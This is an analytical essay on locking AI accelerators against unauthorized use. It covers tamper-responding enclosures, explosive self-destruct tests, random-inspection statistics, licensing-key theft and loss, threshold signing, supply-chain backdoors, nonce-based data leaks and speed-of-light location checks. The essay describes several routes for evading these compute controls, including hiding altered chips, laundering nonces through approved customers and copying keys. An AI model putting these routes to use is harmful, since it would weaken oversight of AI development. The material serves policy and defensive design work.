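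Since TEE.fail, some services that rely on attestation have started checking that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only specific processors they know are in one. This could expose a smuggled chip that tried to join such a service. But the added assurance comes from whoever guards the building, and a smuggler running chips in a private data center would have no reason to seek that assurance.

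## Sealed enclosures, self-destruction and inspection

The main alternative to Petrie's on-die blocks is to seal the accelerator in an enclosure that disables it when someone breaks in. The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from getting an ion beam or a laser close enough to the chip to use it.

The proposal is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, dated April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes an enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data to and from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check, encrypt or block it.

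This processor could do more than a lock can. For example, it could certify that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce licensing by stopping the AI chip if the chip ran too long without a signed license.

Petrie co-wrote all three reports and published the on-die design five months later. The two designs have different weak points. The guarantee processor is a separate chip, and an owner who reached the wiring between it and the AI chip could bypass it, so the lock depends on the enclosure keeping the owner out.

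### Sensing a break-in

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several sensors that could detect tampering. A fine conductor could zigzag through the enclosure's walls while a circuit measured its resistance or capacitance, which would change if someone drilled through it. A radio could measure how its signal travels inside the enclosure, since inserting a tool would disturb the pattern. Researchers have tested a prototype of the radio sensor only against metal probes. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes. Several sensors could each trigger the response to tampering, so an attacker couldn't prevent it by disabling one central alarm.

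A battery would keep the sensors running while the chip was unplugged. Eight months earlier, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a version in which losing battery power also triggers the response, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to die. But a chip left too long in a warehouse would then disable itself.

An enclosure does not need the battery if its walls act as a physical unclonable function. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes walls containing a mesh of electrodes whose capacitances supply the key. Drilling changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer compute the key or decrypt anything that depends on it. Environmental changes also affect the capacitances, so the error correction has to tolerate some variation. The more it tolerates, the more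 damage an attacker may be able to do unnoticed.

Petrie and Aarne also point out that computing the key might take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure would still need active sensors. They add that losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs something encrypted with it, such as firmware. If the same firmware works on every chip, an employee of the manufacturer could defeat this protection on all of them by leaking one copy.

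Heat is the biggest difference between an AI chip and the devices such enclosures protect today. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Air cooling needs openings, which designers might fill with metal foam so that no tool could pass straight through. Liquid cooling could use a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. Heat could also pass through a solid metal wall, but the 2024 report calculates that 2 centimeters of copper would make a 700-watt chip about 42°C hotter than the outside surface.

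### Destroying the chip

The mildest response is to erase the secrets inside the enclosure. This protects a developer's data, but it doesn't stop an owner from using the chip unless the chip needs those secrets to run.

To let a chip be permanently disabled, its designers could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through its circuits. Setting the antifuses would stop the circuits from working. The 2024 report raises the possibility that an automated ion beam could quickly repair them, but with enough antifuses, the repair would be as hard as editing thousands of security blocks. The manufacturer has to design antifuses into the chip, so for existing chips the reports suggest capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, or a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot.

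The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported eight attempts to destroy Nvidia P100s, an older AI chip, with small explosives. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had an unclear result. The talk presents the method as reliable when set up properly, and the detonators cost about $9 each. But eight tests with different arrangements are too few to show how often any one arrangement would work. A manufacturer would also need permits to store and ship the devices, and containment to protect anyone handling them.

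### From unbreakable to good enough

FlexHEG's supporters have lowered their expectations of the enclosure. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* called it essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated tampering, and predicted that this would remove the need for human inspections. The April 2025 overview said that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and would probably need occasional inspections. Petrie and Aarne wrote that states can likely defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device.

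That cost is what matters for unlocking chips in bulk. Self-destruction raises it, but perhaps by less than expected. Petrie's billion-dollar project could buy 20,000 chips at $25,000 each, destroy half of them while learning to open the enclosures, and still have 10,000 working chips and $500 million for research and labor. If three-quarters of the chips were destroyed, ending up with 10,000 working ones would use the whole budget.

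### Cale's objections

In *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, Cale argues that knowing when to destroy the chip is harder than destroying it. To get a feel for the problem, Cale suggests that readers invent a way to detect a break-in, work out how to defeat it, and repeat this three times.

The best reply comes from the security modules that banks use. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model. This is good evidence that an enclosure can detect most intrusions around a small, cool device, but weaker evidence for accelerators, whose connections are more delicate and whose heat may upset the sensors' calibration.

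**Repair.** Cale's next objection is that a sealed enclosure makes a broken chip hard to repair. If nobody can open the enclosure, a minor fault may mean throwing away an expensive chip. If a technician can open it with a digital key, a fault in the circuit that checks the key could make the enclosure impossible to open.

The FlexHEG reports suggest putting one accelerator in each enclosure, so that operators can replace a faulty unit much as they do now. Larger enclosures would be quicker to design but could be very wasteful. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If 300 of these failures had each meant scrapping a sealed chip, the cluster would have been losing chips at a rate of about 2,000 a year, or 13% of its total. With eight chips in each enclosure, the rate would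 have been about 16,000 a year, equal to the whole cluster. This is a worst case, since many faults need only a restart or a repair outside the enclosure. Spare chips in each enclosure would also reduce the losses, because the enclosure could keep working after one chip failed.

**False alarms.** An air-conditioning failure might trigger a temperature sensor meant to detect attacks. Making the sensor less sensitive would avoid this but give attackers more room to experiment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt training on thousands of chips.

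If each enclosure gave a false alarm once in 100 years, a data center with 10,000 of them would have about 100 a year. Destroying a $25,000 chip each time would cost $2.5 million a year, or 1% of the chips' value. At one false alarm per enclosure every ten years, the annual loss would be 10%. The 2024 report lists a tolerable rate as a design goal but gives no figure, and says only that the rate will depend on how designers calibrate the sensors. A two-stage response might help. An ambiguous alarm would lock the chip until an inspector had looked at it, and only a clear breach would destroy it. However, an attacker could then try to keep each step of the break-in ambiguous.

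Cale also imagines an attacker who sabotages the air conditioning to set off the alarms. After the operator had replaced every chip in the data center five times, at a cost of $1.25 billion for 10,000 chips, an executive might well decide to abandon the protection.

The 2025 overview proposes keeping the sensors and the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely through it. This protects well against hackers who break into the guarantee processor, but not against someone who sets off the sensors by overheating the building. That attack would mainly come from a rival or a hostile state, since an owner would be destroying their own chips. Still, an owner might benefit from a few alarms if the authorizer responded by accepting less sensitive sensors.

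If the enclosure is secure only while its design is secret, the design becomes a target for theft. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favor publishing the details, because the states most likely to attack the system would also help to run it and so would know how it worked anyway. Publication would also let independent researchers look for flaws. States that distrusted each other could put one enclosure inside another, with each side building its own.

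This argument is sound for a treaty, but it weakens the comparison with bank modules. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their physical defenses, and Petrie and Aarne suspect that this secrecy is part of the protection. The modules' good record therefore doesn't show that an enclosure with a public design would do as well.

Cale asks whether anyone would be comfortable building 10,000 devices after tests that catch only 90% of the important bugs. If a design started with ten such bugs, the tests would miss one on average, and all 10,000 devices would have it. The FlexHEG reports propose outside attack teams, rewards for finding flaws, and mathematical proofs that parts of the software are correct. A signed update could also fix a bug in the guarantee processor's software, but not a gap in the wire mesh. Physical defenses are also much harder to verify mathematically than software.

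The replies are better on repair and secrecy than on false alarms. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for a tamper-responding enclosure around a working AI accelerator, so a data center can't estimate what the protection would cost.

### Noticing instead of preventing

Cale prefers to keep the chips in a data center that the defenders control, or one that several parties monitor together. An intruder might still steal chips and unlock them, but Cale assumes that putting them to use would take months, which would give others time to respond. Under this arrangement, technicians could open the enclosures for repairs, and the designers wouldn't have to find every bug in advance. The approach depends on noticing a breach and responding seriously to it.

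Petrie and Aarne also recommend starting with tamper evidence. They estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years and could give usable results within one to three years. Some Cold War seals turned out to be ones that could be defeated, but an owner who wanted to unlock thousands of chips would have to defeat thousands of seals on camera without making a visible mistake.

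A large secret operation also needs many people to keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to pass emissions tests.

Aarne and Petrie propose a registry that records who owns each chip, and inspectors who check a random selection of the chips. Each device would log when it was switched off, and the owner would have to explain why, because a chip can't run in a data center while someone is tampering with it using an ion beam. Owners would send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that they couldn't report a chip as broken and then unlock it.

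### What 300 inspections can find

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If *a* is the share of chips that the owner has altered, *d* is the chance that an inspector recognizes an altered chip, and *n* is the number of chips inspected at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *ad*)ⁿ

Suppose that an owner has altered 100 of 10,000 chips and that inspectors always recognize an altered one. If they inspect 300 chips, the chance that they find no altered chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching the owner.

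The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, for a given share of altered chips. In a country with a million registered chips, 300 inspections would also have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 altered chips, the number Petrie wants the lock to prevent. But the chance of finding one falls quickly if the owner alters fewer chips or hides the work well.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of recognizing an altered chip | Result of 300 inspections | Inspections needed for 95% |
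|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 300 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 600 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | 3,000 |

An ion-beam edit could be invisible from outside if the owner replaced the seal convincingly. To find it, inspectors would have to take some chips away and image their circuits, which destroys the chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest similar tests on new devices, in case someone has tampered with production. Testing one device in every 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. (They mislabel the formula in a footnote as the chance of finding none, but the result is correct.) Testing three in every 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%. For a million chips at $25,000 each, this would destroy $75 million worth of chips, or 0.3% of the total, and the imaging would add to the cost. The imaging may cost less than the sample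 size suggests, because Aarne and Petrie would use the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample.

### When inspection fails

The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from all the chips. If the owner keeps the 100 altered chips in another building, inspectors will find none of them, whether they check 300 of the remaining 9,900 chips or all 9,900. The dummy servers in the US smuggling case allegedly served the same purpose.

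A registry helps with this problem because inspectors can ask for particular serial numbers, and the owner has to produce those chips or explain why they are missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting the chips, checking their unique identifiers, and comparing a data center's power use with what its declared chips should need. A thousand undeclared H100s in a data center with 10,000 declared ones would raise the chips' power use by about 10%, which inspectors might notice, but a hundred would raise it by only 1%. None of these checks would reveal chips in a building that inspectors didn't know about.

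Owners may also say that a few chips were lost. If the authorizer accepted this explanation for 1% of a million chips, 10,000 would be unaccounted for, so it would need to set a much lower limit or penalize every missing chip.

An owner can also refuse to let inspectors in. If the chips are still locked, the authorizer can stop signing licenses until the owner relents. Withholding licenses has no effect once the owner has unlocked the chips, although the refusal would at least warn other governments. Inspections can't help against a smuggler whose location is unknown, so the lock has to work without them.

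### Enclosures compared with on-die blocks

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerator makers would need one to four years to add security hardware to their designs. New chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The estimate is for FlexHEG hardware built into accelerators, but on-die blocks would face much the same delays. Enclosures that could fit existing servers would be quicker to deploy.

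| | Sealed enclosure | On-die blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Unknown; the designers aim for 1–2% of the data center's cost, or 5% if regulation requires it | About 0.5–1.5% of the chip's transistors, plus design work |
| Repair | Difficult, because opening the enclosure sets off the response | Technicians can work on the server as usual |
| Time to deploy | 1–3 years for tamper evidence; 2–4 years for a fuller system if integration is easy | Roughly 4–8 years to displace unlocked chips |
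| Chips already sold | Can be added if the owner cooperates | Can't be added |
| Best suited to | Owners who accept inspections and want to avoid being caught | Owners who hold many chips out of inspectors' reach |

Enclosures also can't protect bare AI chips diverted before assembly, when they have no enclosure or guarantee processor yet. The 2024 report suggests pairing each AI chip with one guarantee processor so that the chip won't run without it. The chip would then need a small lock on its own die to check that the processor was genuine.

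For new chips, the strongest design would probably use both the enclosure and the blocks. The enclosure would make it harder to reach the blocks with an ion beam or a laser, and the blocks would keep the chip locked after someone had opened the enclosure. The enclosure could then be fairly simple, without explosives or a highly sensitive alarm, because a break-in would no longer unlock anything by itself.

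### Prototypes and money

The August 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A team was then building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team did not intend the proof of concept to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that monitored a chip's power use in detail. It tested whether the guarantee processor could observe a chip, but did not test whether an enclosure could keep people out.

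They proposed a $10 million to $100 million program to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, and software to check what the chips were computing. Two private funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, supported the explosives tests, which were on a smaller scale. Those tests covered the self-destruct mechanism but not the sensors that would have to trigger it.

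AI companies may pay for much of the remaining work because they want to protect their models from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on accelerators in the secured areas that hold model weights, possibly including erasing sensitive data. Petrie and Aarne gave tamper resistance a lower priority in their own program because they expected this kind of demand.

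The resulting enclosures would need changes before they could protect a lock from the chip's owner. A company protecting its own models will want its staff to be able to open an enclosure, repair the chip and reseal it. In a licensing scheme, the enclosure may have to keep those same employees out.

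## The signing keys and the body that issues licenses

An owner who can't break the chip can attack the authorizer instead. Petrie's main block stores no secret, so the scheme depends on a private key kept elsewhere. Anyone who steals that key can sign a license for any nonce. This attack requires no ion beam or laser, and it doesn't alter the chip, so an inspector who opened one would find no evidence of it.

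The opposite attack is to destroy the key. If someone erased every copy, nobody could sign another license, and every chip would stop permanently once its allowance ran out. With a million chips at $25,000 each, that would disable $25 billion of hardware. The authorizer could not recover from either attack by issuing a new key, because the old public key is part of the chips' wiring.

Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the key in different places in case someone destroys it, although each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

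### Security modules and separate batches

Petrie would keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened computer that signs messages without releasing the key. Even if the module is secure, someone who takes over the computers connected to it can have it sign whatever they like.

Signed nonces limit the damage from a break-in. An intruder with an hour's access to the module can sign only the nonces that chips are waiting on at the time, and each license might last half a day. With the numbered licenses in Petrie's firmware design, the same intruder could sign enough licenses to last for years.

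The authorizer can also leak its key by accident. Each ECDSA signature needs a different secret number *k*. If the authorizer used the same *k* for two licenses, anyone who had both would have two equations with two unknowns, *k* and the private key *d*, and could solve for them. The authorizer can avoid depending on a random number generator by computing *k* from the private key and the nonce.

Petrie also suggests using a different key for each batch of chips. If a million chips came in 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips, the number whose unauthorized use Petrie wants the lock to prevent. Separate keys help only if a thief can't steal all 100 from the same building.

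Each new key also changes the chip's wiring, so the factory needs at least one new mask, the stencil it uses to print a layer of the chip. EAG puts the cost of correcting a design and manufacturing it again at $5 million to $10 million. At that price, 100 batches would add 2–4% to the cost of the chips. The actual cost should be lower, because most of the masks would stay the same.

### Five signatures out of seven

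Another defense is to divide the signing power among several organizations, so that no single one can issue a license. Suppose seven organizations each hold a share of the key, and any five can sign together. Suppose each organization also has, over the life of the chips, a 5% chance of having its share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others.

A thief needs at least five shares. The chance of that is

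21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.0006%

The key becomes unusable if three or more shares are lost, because at most four remain and that is too few to sign. The chance of that is about 0.4%. The table compares other arrangements under the same assumptions.

| Shares needed to sign | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
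| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 7 of 7 | practically zero | 30% |

Requiring every share of a key is dangerous. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the votes. One trustee lost his part, so the association had to throw out the election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It planned to rerun the election with a two-of-three rule, although this would let two trustees decrypt votes without the third, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

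The figures in the table depend on the shares being independent. If all seven organizations used the same model of HSM, and that model had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of theft would be about 1% no matter how many signatures the rule required. The table also leaves out the risk that too few organizations sign. Under a five-of-seven rule, any three organizations could stop every chip by refusing to sign or failing to answer. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the open questions about shared control of AI hardware, and reports that nobody has built a prototype.

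The root key of the internet's domain name system, which computers use to check that the addresses they look up are genuine, already works somewhat like this. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers from outside the organizations that run the system to take part in using the key. Any five of a separate set of seven shares can restore access to the backups. Each person holding a share must prove once a year that they still have it.

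A licensing key would be used much more often than the root key. The root key's operator must be able to hold a signing ceremony at 30 days' notice, and it can sign some records months ahead. An authorizer serving a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licenses a day apiece, would have to sign about 23,000 nonces a second. It could not sign them in advance, because the nonces would not exist yet.

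The seven organizations would therefore have to sign automatically, using servers that were always connected. Dividing the key would help only if each organization checked requests against its own records. If all seven relied on the same list of approved customers, a hacker would only have to change the list.

Hashing all of a chip's nonces into a short fingerprint and signing only the fingerprint would reduce the load from 23,000 signatures a second to about 23. But each block would need a hash circuit to confirm that the fingerprint included its own nonce.

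### Licenses for someone else's chips

An approved customer may be an easier target than the authorizer's vault. A bare nonce doesn't show which chip produced it, so the customer could include nonces from smuggled chips among its own. Petrie's 2025 paper doesn't discuss this fraud, but the design of the main block makes it possible.

The authorizer could limit each company to the number of licenses its registered chips can use. But a license covers an amount of work, and chips are often idle. If a company's 10,000 chips were busy 60% of the time, it could claim its full quota and use the spare 40% of its licenses to run 4,000 smuggled chips nonstop.

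Inspectors could check for this fraud by picking 30 nonces at random from the company's latest request and asking to see the chips that produced them. If 10% of the nonces came from elsewhere, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 had no matching chip. Counting chips would not be enough, because all the registered chips would be present. The inspectors would also have to read the nonces directly from the chips, because a computer in between could relay them from another building.

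Adding a serial number to the message that the authorizer signs would prevent this kind of fraud, but it wouldn't show where the chip is. A front company could register 10,000 chips, ship them abroad, and keep requesting licenses under their real serial numbers. Petrie (2024) notes that smugglers would have to file false applications like these, and that the regulator could stop licensing any chips that an inspection found missing.

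Such an inspection needs a reliable list of who should have each chip. CNAS (2024) wrote that exporters and US officials had no reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends that manufacturers and distributors track shipments and that regular audits check data centers' inventories. The list would have to begin at the factory, because inspectors would not know to look for a chip that disappeared before it was registered.

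### Saving up permission

An owner who expects to be refused licenses can try to save them up. In Petrie's firmware design, the owner could do this by keeping unused license files. The 2024 paper suggests that, before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones.

In the signed-nonce design, the owner would save up allowance instead, because an idle chip keeps its allowance as long as it has power.

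The size of the counter limits how much allowance an owner can save up. A 46-bit counter holds about 14 hours of work at 1.4 billion operations a second. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, which need a larger counter. A 50-bit counter would hold about nine days of work, but a 60-bit counter would let an owner save up 26 years of work. The block should therefore have a separate cap and ignore any allowance above it.

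A longer cap lets a lawful owner work through longer outages, but it also lets a banned owner keep working for longer. With a one-week cap, an owner with 100,000 H100-class chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, could do 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations after the authorizer stopped signing. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 12-hour cap would allow only 1.7 × 10²⁴, but a day-long network failure would then stop every lawful customer it affected.

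Petrie's backup channels, such as satellite links, help when a customer's own connection fails, but not when the authorizer's servers are down. An attack on those servers could stop all the authorizer's customers at once, so the authorizer would need several independent sites, each able to handle the full load.

### Sabotage before the chip is sold

Ansari considers sabotage by states during design or manufacturing a more serious threat than states editing finished chips. The simplest backdoor might be an extra public key in every block. The blocks would then accept licenses from both the authorizer and the saboteur. Ordinary testing would not reveal the extra key, because the tester would need a signature made with the saboteur's private key.

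Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and imaging them. This should work better against sabotage than against a cheating owner. The factory prints every chip from the same masks, so one carefully examined chip could expose a change to the masks, although a saboteur might alter only some of the production run. Building the public key into the wiring also helps, because auditors can compare the imaged wiring with the published key.

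A weakened noise source would be harder to spot. The US National Security Agency (NSA) put a backdoor in a standardized random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. A saboteur could similarly make the blocks draw their nonces from a small set and then collect licenses for all of them.

A saboteur could also use the nonces to leak lawful users' data. Each chip sends out only about 10 kilobytes, so stealing a large model this way would be slow, but two 128-bit nonces are enough to carry a 256-bit encryption key out of a sealed data center.

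There are at least two ways to narrow this channel. The blocks that count their licenses have predictable nonces, so the data center could check every bit before it leaves the building. For random nonces, a trusted computer inside the building could send out only the 32-byte fingerprint for each chip. At two fingerprints a day from each of 10,000 chips, leaking a terabyte would take more than 4,000 years, even if a saboteur could control every bit.

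### A key that nobody can change

Most systems can replace a signing key or algorithm that becomes unsafe, though it may take a while. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, first replaced the domain name system's root key in October 2018, a year later than planned. ICANN says it delayed the change because many network operators had not updated their software. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives October 11, 2026, as the date for the second replacement.

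A public key in a chip's wiring can't be replaced. A manufacturer could build in a spare, but if someone stole the original private key, the chips would still accept licenses signed with it unless they had memory to record that it was no longer valid. Requiring signatures from two separately stored keys on every license would be safer. A thief would then need both, although losing either one would stop the chips.

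The signature algorithm is just as permanent. No known quantum computer can break ECDSA, but a chip designed now might still be running in ten years, so Petrie wants some blocks to use signature algorithms that should resist quantum computers.

Those algorithms are newer, so experts have had less time to find their weaknesses. One of them, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that an AI model had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

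HAWK was only a candidate, so nobody had to replace it. But a manufacturer that had already built it into a chip could not have lengthened the keys. The attack doesn't apply to the other candidates or to ECDSA, but it is a good reason to follow Petrie's plan to use several different algorithms.

The same model improved an attack on AES, the cipher in Petrie's shared-secret blocks. The attack doesn't threaten those blocks, because it works only on a version of AES-128 with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and it needs an impossible amount of data.

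### What the 2026 results mean for ECDSA

The security of RSA, an older signature and encryption method, depends on large numbers being hard to factor. Cook reports in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, in September 2026, and that it was the largest RSA challenge number factored to that point.

This doesn't break ECDSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of a different problem, recovering *d* from the point *dG*. The methods that factor large numbers have no known equivalent that works efficiently on the elliptic curves in common use.

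The record does matter for the choice of curve, though. Cook rates an 862-bit RSA key at about 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes roughly 2⁷⁴ steps. The compact circuit behind Petrie's estimate of the block's size uses a 163-bit curve, which would take about 2⁸⁰ steps to break, only 64 times as many. The comparison is rough, because a step is not the same amount of work in both attacks. Still, a factor of 64 is far too small a margin for a key that has to last for years and could unlock a million chips. A 256-bit curve would take 2⁵⁴ times as many steps as the RSA key, so the lock should use one even though it makes each block larger.

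Another result removed a reason to distrust the most common curves. NIST published them in 2000, using seeds (starting values) that the NSA had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the NSA had picked seeds that produced secretly weak curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

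Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and said that it strengthened confidence in the curves. The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, which is still unexplained. The finding makes deliberate sabotage of the curves much less likely, but it does not prove that ECDSA is secure, and it does not help an attacker.

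### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the company's case against locks of this kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Members of Congress had proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Reber's post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It notes that Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centers. It compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps.

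Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip. Reber writes that the chip's built-in government access created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit, and that the backdoor's existence undermined users' confidence.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies for the bill's supporters that the bill would only check roughly where chips are, which a software update could do without reading anyone's data. It contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, which needed special hardware and was designed to let the government read messages. The group also says that it opposes kill switches and that the bill does not require them, so its reply addresses Nvidia's objection to the bill but not Nvidia's objection to an off-switch.

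Unlike the Clipper Chip's keys, the authorizer's key in Petrie's lock can't decrypt anything. Someone who stole it could use it to run chips without permission but not to read their owners' data. Nvidia's argument that security features should stay under the user's control is weak here because a lock the owner can switch off would not stop a smuggler.

The "single point of failure" argument is stronger, but it applies much more to losing the key than to having it stolen. If someone stole the key, the chips would run without permission, as all AI chips do now. Lawful owners would lose nothing, although a government that had relaxed its export controls because of the lock could be worse off. If the key were lost, every lawful owner's chips would stop, which can't happen today.

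Nvidia already has a central key, which it uses to sign its firmware. Someone who stole it might be able to write firmware that disabled chips. But if Nvidia lost that key, chips already in use would keep working.

Splitting the authorizer's key makes its loss much less likely. With a single key and the 5% risk used above, the expected loss on a million chips would be $1.25 billion, or $1,250 per chip. A five-of-seven rule would reduce it to about $94 per chip. That might be acceptable for a $25,000 accelerator in a data center. But these figures count only the price of the hardware, so they don't justify putting the same lock in a hospital scanner or a radar system, where a sudden stop could kill people.

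## Export controls, treaties and chip-security bills

How much tamper resistance the lock needs depends on how a government uses it. Firmware licensing may be enough for chips that the government would export anyway. If the government would sell chips to a rival only because they have the lock, the lock must withstand attacks by the rival's best laboratories.

### Licensed sales instead of bans

CNAS made the policy case for locked chips in January 2024. It argued that export bans work only if they are far-reaching, but that such bans hurt American chip companies and encourage foreign buyers to avoid American parts. Chips with "operating licenses" could let the government target particular users instead of whole countries. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew each license periodically, and could refuse if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or wouldn't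 take part in a legally required check.

CNAS wanted to reward chip companies for the development work with market access instead of public money. For example, the Commerce Department would promise to relax its policy of normally refusing sales to lower-risk customers in China if the companies built in specified security features. This would give the companies a reason to build good security features, but also to exaggerate how good they were. CNAS therefore also proposed government teams that would attack the chips, and a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing chips.

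The rollout would begin by putting licensing firmware on chips already approved for countries with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, for places that inspectors could visit, followed by chips secure enough to make inspections less necessary.

RAND's paper of the same month paired offline licensing with a second idea, "fixed set", in which a chip would exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A buyer could use small groups but could not join thousands of chips to train a large model. Fixed set needs no authorizer, so the buyer doesn't depend on anyone's servers and nobody has to guard a licensing key.

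But small groups of chips can still run large models. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a model with about 500 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) at one byte per parameter. An owner of 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of it at once. The limit would therefore restrict training much more than the use of finished models.

The chips in a fixed set also have to authenticate one another, which probably means storing a secret in each. An owner who extracted those secrets might be able to make an outside chip pass as a member of the set. The owner would have less incentive to try this than to break a full lock, since the chips already work and the only gain would be larger clusters. RAND cautioned that either mechanism becomes harder to rely on once an adversary has the chips.

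### Checking where a chip is

A government can also ask a chip to prove where it is, and leave it running whatever the answer. The usual method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes a time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, then

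distance to the chip ≤ *ct*/2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers from Johor, in southern Malaysia. Even at the speed of light, a server in Johor would wait 17 milliseconds for a reply from Shenzhen, and signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look closer.

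The method is less useful near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server there would have to receive an answer within about a millisecond to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Each millisecond the chip might have spent computing its signature adds 150 kilometers of uncertainty.

A smuggler who wants to pass the check has to copy the chip's key. A cheap computer in Johor with that key could answer on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Researchers extracted similar keys from Intel and AMD servers in 2025, though not from AI chips.

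A smuggler who doesn't mind failing the location check can disconnect the chip. The government then learns that the chip is missing, which may help it find the front company that bought it, but the chip keeps working. Requiring chips to report their location is therefore much weaker than requiring them to stop running without authorization, because every smuggler would have to break that lock to use the chip.

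Mistakes also do less harm when a failed check leads to a query instead of a shutdown. If one check in 1,000 fails for innocent reasons, checking 10,000 chips daily produces about ten queries a day. A lock with the same failure rate would stop ten chips a day, and each stopped chip could hold up a training run.

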